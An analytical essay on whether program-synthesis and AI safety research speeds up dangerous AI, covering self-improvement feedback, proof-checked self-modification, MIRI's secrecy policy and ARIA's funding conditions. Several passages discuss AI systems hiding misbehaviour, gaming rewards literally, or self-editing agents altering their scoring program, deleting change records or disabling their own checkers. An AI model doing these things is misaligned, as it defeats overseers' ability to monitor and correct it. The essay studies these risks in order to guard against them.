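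AlphaEvolve still depends heavily on people. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used it for mathematics spent many months discovering the unstated constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. A faster search does not solve this familiar problem of specification. The problem also limits how quickly people can apply AlphaEvolve to each new part of AI development, since someone has to work out how to score that part.

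Other developers copied the approach quickly. AlphaEvolve's technical report came out in June 2025, and the first version of *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, followed in October. CodeEvolve matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. This is evidence of high uptake (q) once a method is public. It is weaker evidence about lead time (L), because CodeEvolve's developers could work from AlphaEvolve's report, and nobody knows how long they would have taken without it.

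### One-off gains and gains that compound

A faster kernel reduces the cost of training from then on, but it does not in itself help anyone find another faster kernel. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a "recursive gain" as one in which a system helps build its own replacement, and the replacement can then achieve a similar improvement with less effort, or a bigger one with the same effort. The paper reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for gains that continue across a sequence of systems. The 11 points in the Darwin Gödel Machine's results may be a recursive gain, but they do not show that such gains would continue.

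An indirect loop is possible even for kernels. A company that trains its models more cheaply can afford a better model, the better model can propose better programs, and one of those may be another faster kernel. Suppose that the first gain is g and that each gain leads to a further one λ times its size. The total is

g + λg + λ²g + … = g/(1 − λ), if λ is less than 1.

A first gain of 1% therefore leads to a total gain of 1.43% when λ = 0.3. When λ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the improvement sustains itself until something else stops it.

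| λ | After the first gain and four more rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 0.3 | 1.43% | 1.43% |
| 0.6 | 2.31% | 2.50% |
| 0.9 | 4.10% | 10.00% |
| 1 | 5.00% | No limit |

The middle column matters because rounds take time. If each round requires a new model, and a new model takes six months, four rounds take two years. At λ = 0.9, less than half of the eventual gain would have arrived by then.

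The same multiplier applies to how many days a grant brings dangerous AI forward. If a result appears a year early, everything that follows from it also appears a year early. The modest programme in the earlier table brought dangerous AI forward by 1.8 days. This rises to 2.6 days with λ at 0.3 and to 18 with λ at 0.9, not far below the 24 days at which the illustrative grant broke even. If λ reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, but the lead time still sets a limit. If somebody else would have started the same self-sustaining loop a year later, the programme would bring dangerous AI forward by at most a year, which is still about 15 times the break-even figure.

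A research project can also raise λ, which does more harm than the project's own first gain suggests. Raising λ from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the eventual value of a 1% gain from 2.5% to 3.3%, and this applies to every gain anyone makes, including those unrelated to the project. A better kernel contributes to g, while a better method of searching for improvements to AI contributes to λ, as does a hyperagent's improvement procedure if it works on real AI research.

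In practice λ is unlikely to stay constant. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of its own development until another part limits progress. For instance, if a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast. Parts that AI cannot improve are another limit. Suppose training has two stages that each use 50 units of compute. If program search cuts one stage's compute by a factor of ten, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Cutting it by a factor of a hundred instead would lower the total only to 50.5.

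Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where checking an answer takes little time or compute, which is also where program search works best. A company can time a new kernel in seconds, but to judge a new neural network design it may have to train a network. Program search is therefore more likely to produce a temporary burst of progress than self-sustaining improvement, unless it also reduces the time or compute needed for experiments like these training runs.

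### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, also estimated whether AI development has reached the point at which it would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1.

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, which makes the last quantity 6.5. The condition therefore holds if one extra point on the index increases research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

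Nobody has measured the actual increase, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that its models made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. That is below the threshold, and they conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves.

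Dividing 9% by 15% gives a λ of roughly 0.6. This is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and because faster engineers do not speed up research by the same factor. They also cite a survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which technical workers said AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A twofold increase gives a λ of just under 0.3. With λ between 0.3 and 0.6, feedback multiplies a spillover by about 1.4 to 2.5, which is enough to affect a close decision but not to outweigh every other consideration.

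Those values are averages over a period of rapid change, and λ may be higher today. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for its 2025 models. Cunningham and colleagues take such figures as signs that the loop is strengthening, and self-sustaining acceleration in the near future remains possible under their model.

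However, neither company's figure measures how fast AI itself is improving. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against treating useful research assistance as evidence of sustained self-improvement. Much of AI research is running experiments, and an agent that writes code ten times faster still has to wait for a chip to run it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent 90% of its research computing on experiments and 10% on the final training of its products.

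How much each lost day matters also depends on what the loop speeds up. If AI accelerated safety research as much as capabilities research, developers would have less calendar time to prepare but could do more with it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that safety research may be harder to accelerate because its progress is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. They found little data on the question and recommended that companies compare the two. Program search also favours capabilities, because it needs a score and a kernel's speed is much easier to score than an AI system's honesty.

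### Cheap proofs and the brake on self-modification

Apart from any use of proof checkers as training rewards, proof research could make it easier for AI systems to modify themselves. Schmidhuber's machine remained theoretical because the proofs were too hard to find, and a safety programme such as ARIA's aims to make some proofs easier to produce. Proof research could also reduce the need for human review, which is slow. At a careful company, somebody reads a change to important code before it goes into use. If a proof checker could approve the change instead, a self-improving system might make a thousand changes in the time it now takes to make ten.

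Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect pressure in this direction. Automated researchers would produce more experiments, code and decisions than people could easily review. People who stopped doing the detailed work could also lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. A manager might then welcome a certificate that seemed to make review unnecessary.

A safety programme would probably make it easier to prove that code meets a specification, but Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a different kind of proof. It has to prove that new code will lead to greater success in future, and nobody can yet prove this for a system built around a neural network. Easier proofs of correctness would mostly help with changes that preserve a program's behaviour, such as a faster kernel that gives the same results. Such changes bring real gains, but their maximum benefit is smaller than that of other changes.

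Proofs of correctness would have done little for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its best changes altered what the agent did, and only a trial could show whether they helped. About 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, and testing each one on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so those tests alone made up about $14,000 of the $22,000 total. Proving that each new editor worked as intended would not have made any of these tests unnecessary.

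The reply to the worry is that developers already let AI systems modify themselves without proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote itself without a proof or a person's approval for each change, although the researchers monitored it and kept it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect. A system that had to prove something about every change would be more constrained. For most developers, the relevant comparison is between checked and unchecked changes, because few of them would stop modifying their systems just because proofs were hard to produce.

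Checked changes are safer only if the specification covers something that matters for safety. For a self-editing agent, the specification might require that no version can alter the program that scores it, delete the record of its changes, or open a network connection. These are properties of explicit code, so a checker could test them before each new version ran, while benchmarks still measured whether the version was better. In their paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest including a part that the system cannot modify and that can halt the rest. The hyperagents also could not change how the researchers evaluated them, a restriction imposed partly for safety.

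Such a proof would cover the scaffold but not the neural network inside it. If the rules allow an agent to send email, it can send a harmful one without breaking them. The checker also has to stay outside the code that the system can edit, which Schmidhuber's design does not require. *2006* (2007), an article on the history and future of AI, points out that a Gödel machine could even make a rewrite that destroyed its own proof searcher, if it had first proved the rewrite optimal. This is consistent with the machine's goal, but it would be a problem for people who wanted to keep checking the system.

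The reply is stronger than the worry where developers already let systems modify themselves, as long as they use proofs alongside tests and human review. The worry is stronger at a company that still reviews every change but would stop reviewing them once it had a checker. Tools that verify limits on what a self-editing agent can do add to safety and barely affect λ, while tools that verify faster versions of AI training code mainly help speed up training.

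Funders also have to consider what their own grantees build. None of the organisations that paid for these systems is devoted to AI safety, but a small safety team could manage $22,000 and two weeks, and the code for the Darwin Gödel Machine is public. A team studying self-modification could have a working system within a month. Before the first run, the team should set limits on what the system can change, because a specification written afterwards would have to be checked against code the system had already rewritten.

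## What follows if the safer design works

A proof checker, a skill library or a faster search method contributes to general AI when companies add it to systems built around neural networks. Program-synthesis research could also produce a new way to build general AI, largely from explicit programs. Its supporters hope for this, because developers can adopt a safer design only if it exists and performs well. But even if each such system were safer, the total risk could rise if many more people could build one or if the first arrived years earlier.

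### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, faced this problem in 2018. Its researchers were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by adjusting their numbers in many small steps. They wanted a method that was transparent from the start and could be applied as widely, but they were not trying to make it faster or easier to use. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, explained their uncertainty by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory.

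Computers round numbers, and the errors build up. A computer that keeps three decimal places stores a third as 0.333, and multiplying that by three gives 0.999 instead of 1. Interval arithmetic stores two numbers, one too low and one too high. A third lies between 0.333 and 0.334, so three times a third lies between 0.999 and 1.002. The user knows how large the error can be, but the computer has to do two multiplications instead of one. Soares pointed out that somebody who discovers interval arithmetic does not risk speeding up the matrix multiplications in a neural network.

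Researchers relied heavily on probability theory when they discovered machine learning, and they still use it to reason about their algorithms, although it cannot recognise a cat in a photograph either, and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. Soares wanted to share MIRI's results as widely as possible if they turned out like interval arithmetic, so that AI companies would adopt them, but he was much less sure that sharing them would do any good if they turned out like probability theory. He also thought it very hard to tell in advance which they would resemble, because an idea's important consequences may appear five or ten years later. MIRI decided to keep most of its new work private.

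Proof certificates are the closest thing in program synthesis to interval arithmetic. A certificate is a proof that comes with a program so that anyone with a checker can verify it. Producing one takes extra work and doesn't make the program run faster. A company that didn't care about safety would have little use for certificates, except to train models or replace human review.

Readable programs can provide some of the general understanding that probability theory does. People who understand why a program works can improve it or apply the idea elsewhere. If researchers rewrote a neural network's planning skill as a few pages of code, they and everyone who read the code would learn something general about planning.

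Research on learned libraries is even closer to general AI. The libraries themselves may not matter much, since LILO's results suggest that a strong language model gains little from them. But a good theory of which concepts a machine should keep, and when it should form new ones, could change how people build all kinds of learning systems. DreamCoder's rule of keeping whatever shortens the total code is an early attempt at such a theory.

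Neither comparison fits efficient search. Probability theory needed much more work before anyone could use it to sort photographs, but a company could run a faster search algorithm on the day it came out. Soares did not need a comparison for discoveries of this kind because MIRI was not trying to make any.

Researchers who want companies to adopt a safer design can't easily avoid the question of whether their work would speed up general AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends reducing the trade-off between safety and performance, typically by making a safe design perform better. For a design made of explicit programs, that mostly means improving the search for those programs.

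### A readable design that many people could build

Advocates of program synthesis often promise that it will need less data and computing. DreamCoder learned from one or two hundred tasks, and DARPA backs hybrid systems partly because machine learning uses so much of both. If general AI also needed less data and computing, it would be harder to control who builds it.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) describes what might follow from "brain-like" AI, which would use the learning methods of the human brain. He expects it to replace language models as the route to superintelligence. He guesses that somebody could train a human-level version from scratch on roughly one consumer graphics card, and estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computing that developers used for language models in 2022.

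GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, so training the new system with a thousandth as many would take 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. If a government inspected every training run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, it would inspect GPT-4's but not the new system's, which would be 500 times smaller than the threshold. Ten chips that each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second could train the new system in 58 days. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could build such a system, and he thinks it would help only marginally if governments knew what was running in every giant data centre.

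Readable code protects people only if the builder reads it and acts on what it shows. If each builder has a 1% chance of missing a fatal flaw, independently of the others, the chance that at least one misses it is 4.9% with five builders and 63% with 100. To keep the risk at 4.9% with 100 builders, each would need a failure rate of 0.05%, a twentieth of the original. Some builders may also not want the safeguards, and readable code would make them easier to find and remove.

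There may also be little time to read the code the system writes. Byrnes thinks that the new kind of AI will look irrelevant until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. He estimates that getting from one stage to the other will take between zero and 30 person-years of research, over two years or less. Until then, he expects it to get about as much attention as probabilistic programming gets now, with a few benchmarks, a few customers and some enthusiasts. A fast system could write a million lines of code in days, but a reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour would need 5,000 hours to read them, or about two and a half working years.

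Only some of this applies to program synthesis. Any design that needs little computing would have the same consequences for chip limits and the number of builders. But Byrnes bases his belief that so little computing is enough on the human brain, which proves that some algorithm can learn this way. There is no such proof for program synthesis, and Byrnes says in *Foom & Doom 2* that he does not mean evolutionary search.

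His reasons for expecting brain-like AI to be dangerous apply in part to program search. In his view, today's language models behave fairly well mainly because they learned to imitate human writing. An AI that learns by pursuing a reward, without that training, may satisfy its reward function literally but in a way nobody wanted. A program search that learns from a few examples and a score would have the same weakness. If a language model proposed the programs, they would reflect some human habits, but the search would still keep whichever programs scored best.

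A commenter on Byrnes's first post argues for a slower transition, in which developers would first have a weaker, less efficient version of the new method, combine it with language models and run it on many chips. The commenter expects somebody with a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. One of the commenter's examples is Go, where going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one probably takes 30 to 300 times as much computing, which leaves some room for intermediate stages.

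For program synthesis, the commenter's account seems more likely than Byrnes's. LILO and AlphaEvolve already rely on language models to propose programs, and a search that needs a frontier model also needs the computing used to train it. The first general AI to come out of program search would then probably belong to a company with large data centres. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly argues that a leading company that chose to pursue any new method could quickly give it the computing already bought for language models. The post also suggests that progress might continue at its old rate, with companies turning to the new method when the old one stalled.

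Chip limits would still become less effective later, as researchers made the design cheaper and smaller groups caught up. Whether lower costs are harmful depends partly on which costs fall. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) studies the effect of cheaper inputs using a mathematical model of competing developers. In the model, cheaper inputs can improve or reduce safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing.

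A more efficient method acts like cheaper computing. Suppose that searching for a program and proving it safe each cost $1 million, so a developer who skips the proof saves half. If search then becomes a thousand times cheaper and proof only ten times cheaper, the costs are $1,000 and $100,000, and skipping the proof saves 99%. The whole process is cheaper, but a careless developer has more reason to skip the proof. The opposite would happen if proof costs fell faster than search costs, so a funder should care about the ratio between the two costs as well as the total.

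### Ndea and the same design without the safety programme

François Chollet and Mike Knoop are already pursuing a design of this kind for its capability. Chollet created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, and the ARC benchmark, a set of puzzles that tests how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. He and Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched Ndea, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. Ndea aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and use it to speed up science. The start-up investor Y Combinator's profile of the company, *Ndea*, lists 15 staff and gives the company's first goal as merging deep learning with program synthesis. The profile does not give safety as a reason for the work.

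Ndea plans to use neural networks to guide the search for programs. It says on its website that this would let a system acquire skills "from minimal data". Chollet went further in an April 2026 interview that Ndea quoted online, saying that the company was trying to build an alternative to deep learning itself, which he called "Symbolic Descent". He was describing work in progress, and the profile gives no technical results either. Ndea is evidence that capable people want this design, but it has not yet produced evidence that the design works.

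The case for needing Ndea's approach has also weakened. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) argued that deep learning alone was not enough to beat the version of the benchmark that existed then. When the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026, Chollet said that even the top models scored below 1% on its game-like puzzles, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A large company had therefore made rapid progress on Chollet's own test without Ndea's system. Ndea's approach might still be able to learn from less data, but it is now harder to argue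 that general AI has to wait for it.

A safety grant could add to Ndea's effort or draw people away from it. If a funder pays ten experienced researchers to write specifications and audit tools, and eight of them would otherwise have worked on program search at Ndea or a large laboratory, the grant takes eight people out of capability work. If the funder instead pays ten new graduates to improve program search, it adds ten people to a field in which one of the most ambitious companies has a staff of 15. That company may later hire the graduates and use skills the safety funder paid for them to learn.

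How much a safety grant speeds up general AI depends on whether it funds one component or the whole design. Ndea says that every frontier laboratory is starting to explore program synthesis, but that most consider it only a small component of what AGI needs. If that is right, other groups would probably have found a better search method soon anyway, so a grant for one would bring it forward only a little. Fewer groups are trying to build general AI mainly out of programs, so a grant that completed the whole design could make it available much sooner.

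### Whether the builders of alternatives only add to the risk

In *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, a thread on an AI safety forum, the original poster suggested HOUDINI, a system that searches for ways to combine neural networks and keeps the trained pieces in a growing library. People can read how the pieces fit together, but not what happens inside each network. One commenter bluntly objected to all such projects, saying that nobody knows of a neurosymbolic design that is meaningfully safer than deep learning, and that the start-ups building these systems are "just adding to the AI-risk problem".

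Byrnes largely agrees. Almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful describes the work in safety-sounding terms, such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He thinks most of them are sincere but wrong. People who campaign against large language models may unintentionally help these researchers, who can agree with every criticism and present their own work as the answer.

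The objection currently holds for general AI. A verified sorting function is safer than an unverified one, but nobody has built a general AI out of explicit programs and shown that it is safer than an equally capable neural network. HOUDINI illustrates the difficulty because it still contains unreadable parts, which may do most of the computation. A weak system will usually look safe whatever it is made of, so a funder could ask for any new design to be compared with a neural network that does the same tasks equally well. The test would count how many faults inspectors find in each system before it causes harm.

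However, the commenter who made the objection also called the lack of alignment research on neurosymbolic systems a big mistake. The two opinions are consistent, because the commenter objected to building the alternatives, and that objection doesn't apply to a grant to study their dangers. If companies like Ndea might succeed, somebody should work out how to make their systems safe, and can do much of that work without making the systems more capable.

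The rest of the thread is about adoption. One participant doubted that a safer design could displace the current one, saying that 77% of venture funding was going to existing approaches, and 26% to OpenAI alone. Another replied that a general AI with strong safety guarantees would surely attract money and staff. The first agreed, but thought it would be very hard to develop general AI before the big companies did. This participant suggested developing the design far enough to show that it works, is safer and causes only modest delay, and then persuading the leading companies to use it, perhaps by selling the start-up to one of them.

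Selling the start-up to a company with enormous computing power is probably the most realistic path to adoption, but it also gives that company the entire design. The plan succeeds if the buyer keeps the guarantees, but if it keeps only the search method, the start-up will have done the buyer's capability research.

### What guarantees do to sales and permits

A credible guarantee removes a reason for keeping a powerful system out of use. This is often a benefit, as when a hospital replaces unreliable software with a verified program. It can also lead a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

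Suppose a company can earn $1 billion by releasing a system and would lose $10 billion in a serious accident. Other people would lose a further $200 billion, which the company ignores. It will release the system if it thinks the chance of an accident is below 10%.

| Chance of accident without the guarantee | Chance with it | What changes | Expected loss to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 5% | The company releases the system either way | Falls from $18 billion to $10 billion |
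| 15% | 8% | The company now releases the system | Rises from nothing to $16 billion |
| 15% | 0.1% | The company now releases the system | Rises from nothing to $0.2 billion |

The guarantee in the middle row makes the system almost twice as safe but leaves other people much worse off. With the stronger guarantee in the last row, the company's profit exceeds the expected harm. Partial guarantees are therefore more worrying, especially if customers or regulators treat them as complete. Wider use can also outweigh the added safety. If a guarantee halves the chance of an accident in each system but three times as many customers buy one, the expected number of accidents rises by half.

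A guarantee can also hide problems. People often discover that a system is unsafe through small failures, which also make customers cautious. If proofs eliminated the ordinary failures but the specification didn't cover a rare catastrophic one, a company could have years of excellent results and strong sales before anything went wrong.

This effect does not require any gain in capability, so even a result like interval arithmetic can speed up AI. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on making neural networks more transparent and controllable, says that its method does not broadly improve general capabilities because it only nudges the behaviour of a fixed model. But when the researchers had to name a way in which it might hasten danger, they answered that people might worry less about AI systems that conceal their aims, which could encourage companies or countries to race harder.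 Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly warn that pursuing safety can sometimes make the risks arrive sooner.

Certificates may have the largest effect of this kind, though they looked like the most harmless part of program synthesis. Buyers or regulators would ask to see them, so having them could increase sales. More sales would bring in more investment, which the company could spend on other AI, including systems with no certificate.

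Regulators could also use guarantees to slow companies down. While nobody can prove that a powerful system is safe, a law requiring such proof amounts to a ban, and few governments would pass it. Once one company has shown that it can prove its system safe at a reasonable cost, a government can require the same of the others. That requirement would restrict unverified systems while allowing verified ones onto the market. A research funder does not control whether governments do this, but it can favor guarantees that a regulator could check and apply to several companies' products.

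### If general AI is already close

A new design could speed up general AI only if there were time for it to influence capabilities. Soares argued that if deep learning was already on the brink of general AI, MIRI's new foundations were unlikely to have that influence before general AI arrived. Spillover would then matter less, and most of the research's value would come from whatever applied directly to neural networks. He thought short timelines were plausible, but he was not willing to commit MIRI to a plan that was safe only if timelines were short.

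In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society noted that neither man defined the term. But because serious people are making that claim, a funder has to consider futures in which a new design comes too late.

Suppose a new design will take eight years to become dangerous, if it works at all. The table gives three possible dates for dangerous AI by the ordinary route, with an invented probability for each. The last column assumes that another group, such as Ndea, would finish the same design a year later.

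| Ordinary route takes | Probability | Time lost if nobody else builds the design | Time lost if another group is a year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 50% | None | None |
| 10 years | 30% | 2 years | 1 year |
| 20 years | 20% | 12 years | 1 year |
| Average | | 3 years | 6 months |

If the research has a 1% chance of success, the expected loss is about 11 days if nobody else is building the design and just under two days if a competitor is a year behind. The safety benefit also shrinks, because the new design is of no use if ordinary AI arrives in three years. If every developer adopted the design in the other futures, and it cut the risk by the 10 points assumed earlier, the gain would be worth about six days. On balance, the project would then be harmful without a competitor and beneficial with one. Most of the possible loss comes from the 20-year future, so somebody who is confident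 that general AI is near can largely disregard that loss.

The arrival date of a new design is just as uncertain. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates it from a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the last breakthrough was T years ago, the chance of another within t years is t/(T + t). The transformer, the type of network behind language models, appeared nine years before the post, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and 50% within nine. This estimate is very rough because it uses only the date of the last breakthrough, but it means a short timeline for language models doesn't guarantee that a new design will come too late.

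If general AI is likely to arrive soon, a funder who still wanted to back program synthesis would choose work that applies to existing models, such as checking the code they write or limiting what an agent can do. AI companies could also adopt that work soonest. Short timelines therefore make spillover from a new foundation for AI less worrying, but they don't reduce spillover from the parts that companies can already use.

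## Secrecy, security and release rules as limits on spillover

A funder can still try to control when, or whether, AI companies get research they could use immediately. MIRI kept most of its new results private from 2018. ARIA wrote strict security and governance conditions for an £18 million award in 2025, but cancelled the award before choosing a winner and moved the money to software that anyone will be able to use.

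### MIRI's closed research

In the new research it began in 2017, MIRI built software to test its ideas about optimisation. Its researchers wrote much of this software in Haskell, a programming language based on mathematical functions, and often reasoned about their code with type theory, which studies what kinds of data a piece of code can accept and return. These methods make the work related to program synthesis, but MIRI's staff wrote programs to understand optimisation and were not trying to get a computer to write programs from examples or specifications.

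In 2018, Soares announced that MIRI's results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". A result stayed inside MIRI unless somebody decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI adopted the policy partly for fear of helping AI companies, but also because Soares expected secrecy to make the research faster.

Soares described the work's aim as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Outsiders can do little with the early results of such work. Soares compared them to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations. Keeping early results private could also save MIRI's researchers the time needed to explain half-formed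 ideas and defend them to a wide audience.

The worry about capabilities mattered partly because it affected how the researchers thought. They knew that an insight might help AI companies years later, and some reported avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered. They said they thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The new policy let them think of ideas and discuss them with colleagues first, and consider the possible harm only when somebody wanted to publish. The evidence for this benefit is just the researchers' own impressions. Still, it suggests that asking safety researchers to avoid spillover has a drawback, since people who avoid every idea that might help capabilities will miss some good ideas about safety.

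Soares listed five drawbacks of the policy. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, though he hoped to offset part of this. Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights, but this did not worry him much because few outsiders were using its ideas anyway. He expected MIRI to feel the full effect of the other three: it would get less feedback from researchers elsewhere, donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support, and keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

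The loss of donors does not seem to have been severe. MIRI (2020) expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year. But about two-thirds of the support it listed, $4.38 million, came from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder. A group that can show its work to only a few people will probably depend on a few donors who trust it.

### What outsiders can learn from a secret failure

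In the same update, MIRI announced that the part of the closed research that most excited Soares had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as his main work, partly because progress was too slow for the time they thought was left before general AI. Soares did not know whether they had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments.

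An outsider can learn a little from this. Suppose that in 2017 somebody saw a 20% chance that a transparent alternative to gradient descent was within reach and, if it was, a 30% chance that a team like MIRI's would find it by 2020. The team would then have a 94% chance of failing, including a 14% chance of failing even though the alternative was within reach. Failure should therefore lower the estimate from 20% to about 15% (14/94).

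Published results might have changed the estimate much more. Evidence of a clear flaw in the theory could have brought it close to zero, while signs of a badly run project would have left it near 20%. Without those results, another team cannot tell which ideas MIRI tried and might spend three years on the same ones.

Nobody outside MIRI can tell whether its secrecy policy prevented any spillover. If the research produced nothing that would have helped AI companies, there was no spillover to prevent. It is also unclear whether secrecy contributed to the failure. Open projects often fail too, but if the cause was a flaw in the theory, one of Soares's three possible explanations, outside critics might have found it sooner.

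MIRI's failure is weaker evidence about current program synthesis, because DreamCoder and AlphaEvolve do well-defined tasks, whereas MIRI was looking for a new foundation as widely applicable as gradient descent. The failure is a modest reason to doubt that anyone will soon build general AI out of transparent parts.

### The conditions on ARIA's £18 million

In 2025, ARIA planned to give almost a third of its £59 million Safeguarded AI budget to a single organisation that would turn frontier models into the parts of a gatekeeper. The organisation would train AI to build models of the world, reason about them, verify that plans were safe, and control physical systems. Dalrymple's April 2025 call for applicants described these capabilities as potentially "dual-use", meaning usable for harm as well as good. ARIA offered up to five small teams a total of £1 million to prepare full proposals over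 three and a half months, and reserved the right to choose none of them.

The full application put unusual weight on governance. According to Dalrymple's second call, in June 2025, it allowed up to 40 pages for the organisational questions and up to ten for the technical ones. ARIA's main stated reason for its conditions was the risk of misuse, though it also wanted to avoid giving anyone a reason to race ahead at the expense of safety. The conditions would have limited several forms of capability spillover, although preventing spillover as such was not ARIA's aim.

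| ARIA's condition | Spillover it could have limited |
|---|---|
| Secure working environment | Outsiders steal or copy model weights and algorithms |
| No for-profit company as the host | The host builds the results into its own commercial AI |
| No university as the direct host | Results spread through ordinary academic openness |
| Board with the sole mission of serving humanity | Managers later relax the rules to earn money |
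| Review of each release | Papers, licences, weights or access to a model reach AI developers by default |
| Protection of the organisation's inventions | A spin-off or an exclusive licensee gets the method without the mission |

ARIA said it excluded companies and universities because it did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards. It gave no further detail, but universities rely on visitors, open seminars and early publication, which make it hard to keep an algorithm secret. ARIA also planned an outside check on the release reviews, in which a different group of grantees would look for weaknesses in how the organisation made its decisions.

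These conditions left some gaps. A leading AI company could not host the work itself, but it could set up an affiliated non-profit in the UK. The two would need separate boards and legal structures, yet they could share staff, money and branding. The security measures would have protected the weights, but an engineer who worked for both organisations could still have carried useful ideas from one to the other. Applicants also had to secure at least £3.6 million from other sources, which might have included companies that wanted something in return. ARIA asked applicants how they would raise this money without weakening their governance.

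The conditions offered less protection against a self-improving system inside the project. ARIA asked applicants how they would use increasingly automated AI research to speed up their own work. The secure environment would have kept the results from outsiders, and the board could have stopped a dangerous experiment because its mission covered development as well as release. But ARIA left applicants to set the rules on which parts of an AI system's code the system itself could change.

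None of the conditions could have hidden a success either, because ARIA wanted to show publicly that a verified controller could outperform an ordinary one. Competitors who saw such a demonstration would know that the approach worked, even without seeing an algorithm, and could assign their own staff to it.

In one of its technical questions, ARIA asked applicants to predict how their measures of success would change over two years, given both their own work and general progress in AI. The question would be useful to any funder, because separating the two effects helps to estimate the lead time.

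### Why ARIA cancelled the award

By late 2025, Dalrymple thought general progress in AI would provide much of what the award was meant to buy. He told ARIA in its November interview that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Shortly before the application deadline, he mentioned to colleagues that they would probably select nobody, because a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once. Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

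ARIA cancelled the award, so nobody knows whether any non-profit could have met its conditions, or would have kept to them once it had something valuable to sell.

The evidence for ARIA's judgement is stronger for some capabilities than for others. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA later cited, off-the-shelf language models turned specifications into verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. General models have since improved, and companies have good reasons to keep making them better at verified code. But the cancelled award's first objective was to represent experts' knowledge of things like epidemics and power grids in mathematical models that people could audit, and success at verified code does not show that this capability will arrive by default.

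ARIA gave a related reason for dropping another plan, to fund a second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to the programme's web page, updated after Dalrymple became its technical adviser, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If companies offer powerful general models to the public anyway, restricting access to one more specialised system protects people less, though it may still help. Releasing that system adds to the danger if it can do something the available ones cannot, and a funder would have to check this for each system.

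### Open tools and cybersecurity since May 2026

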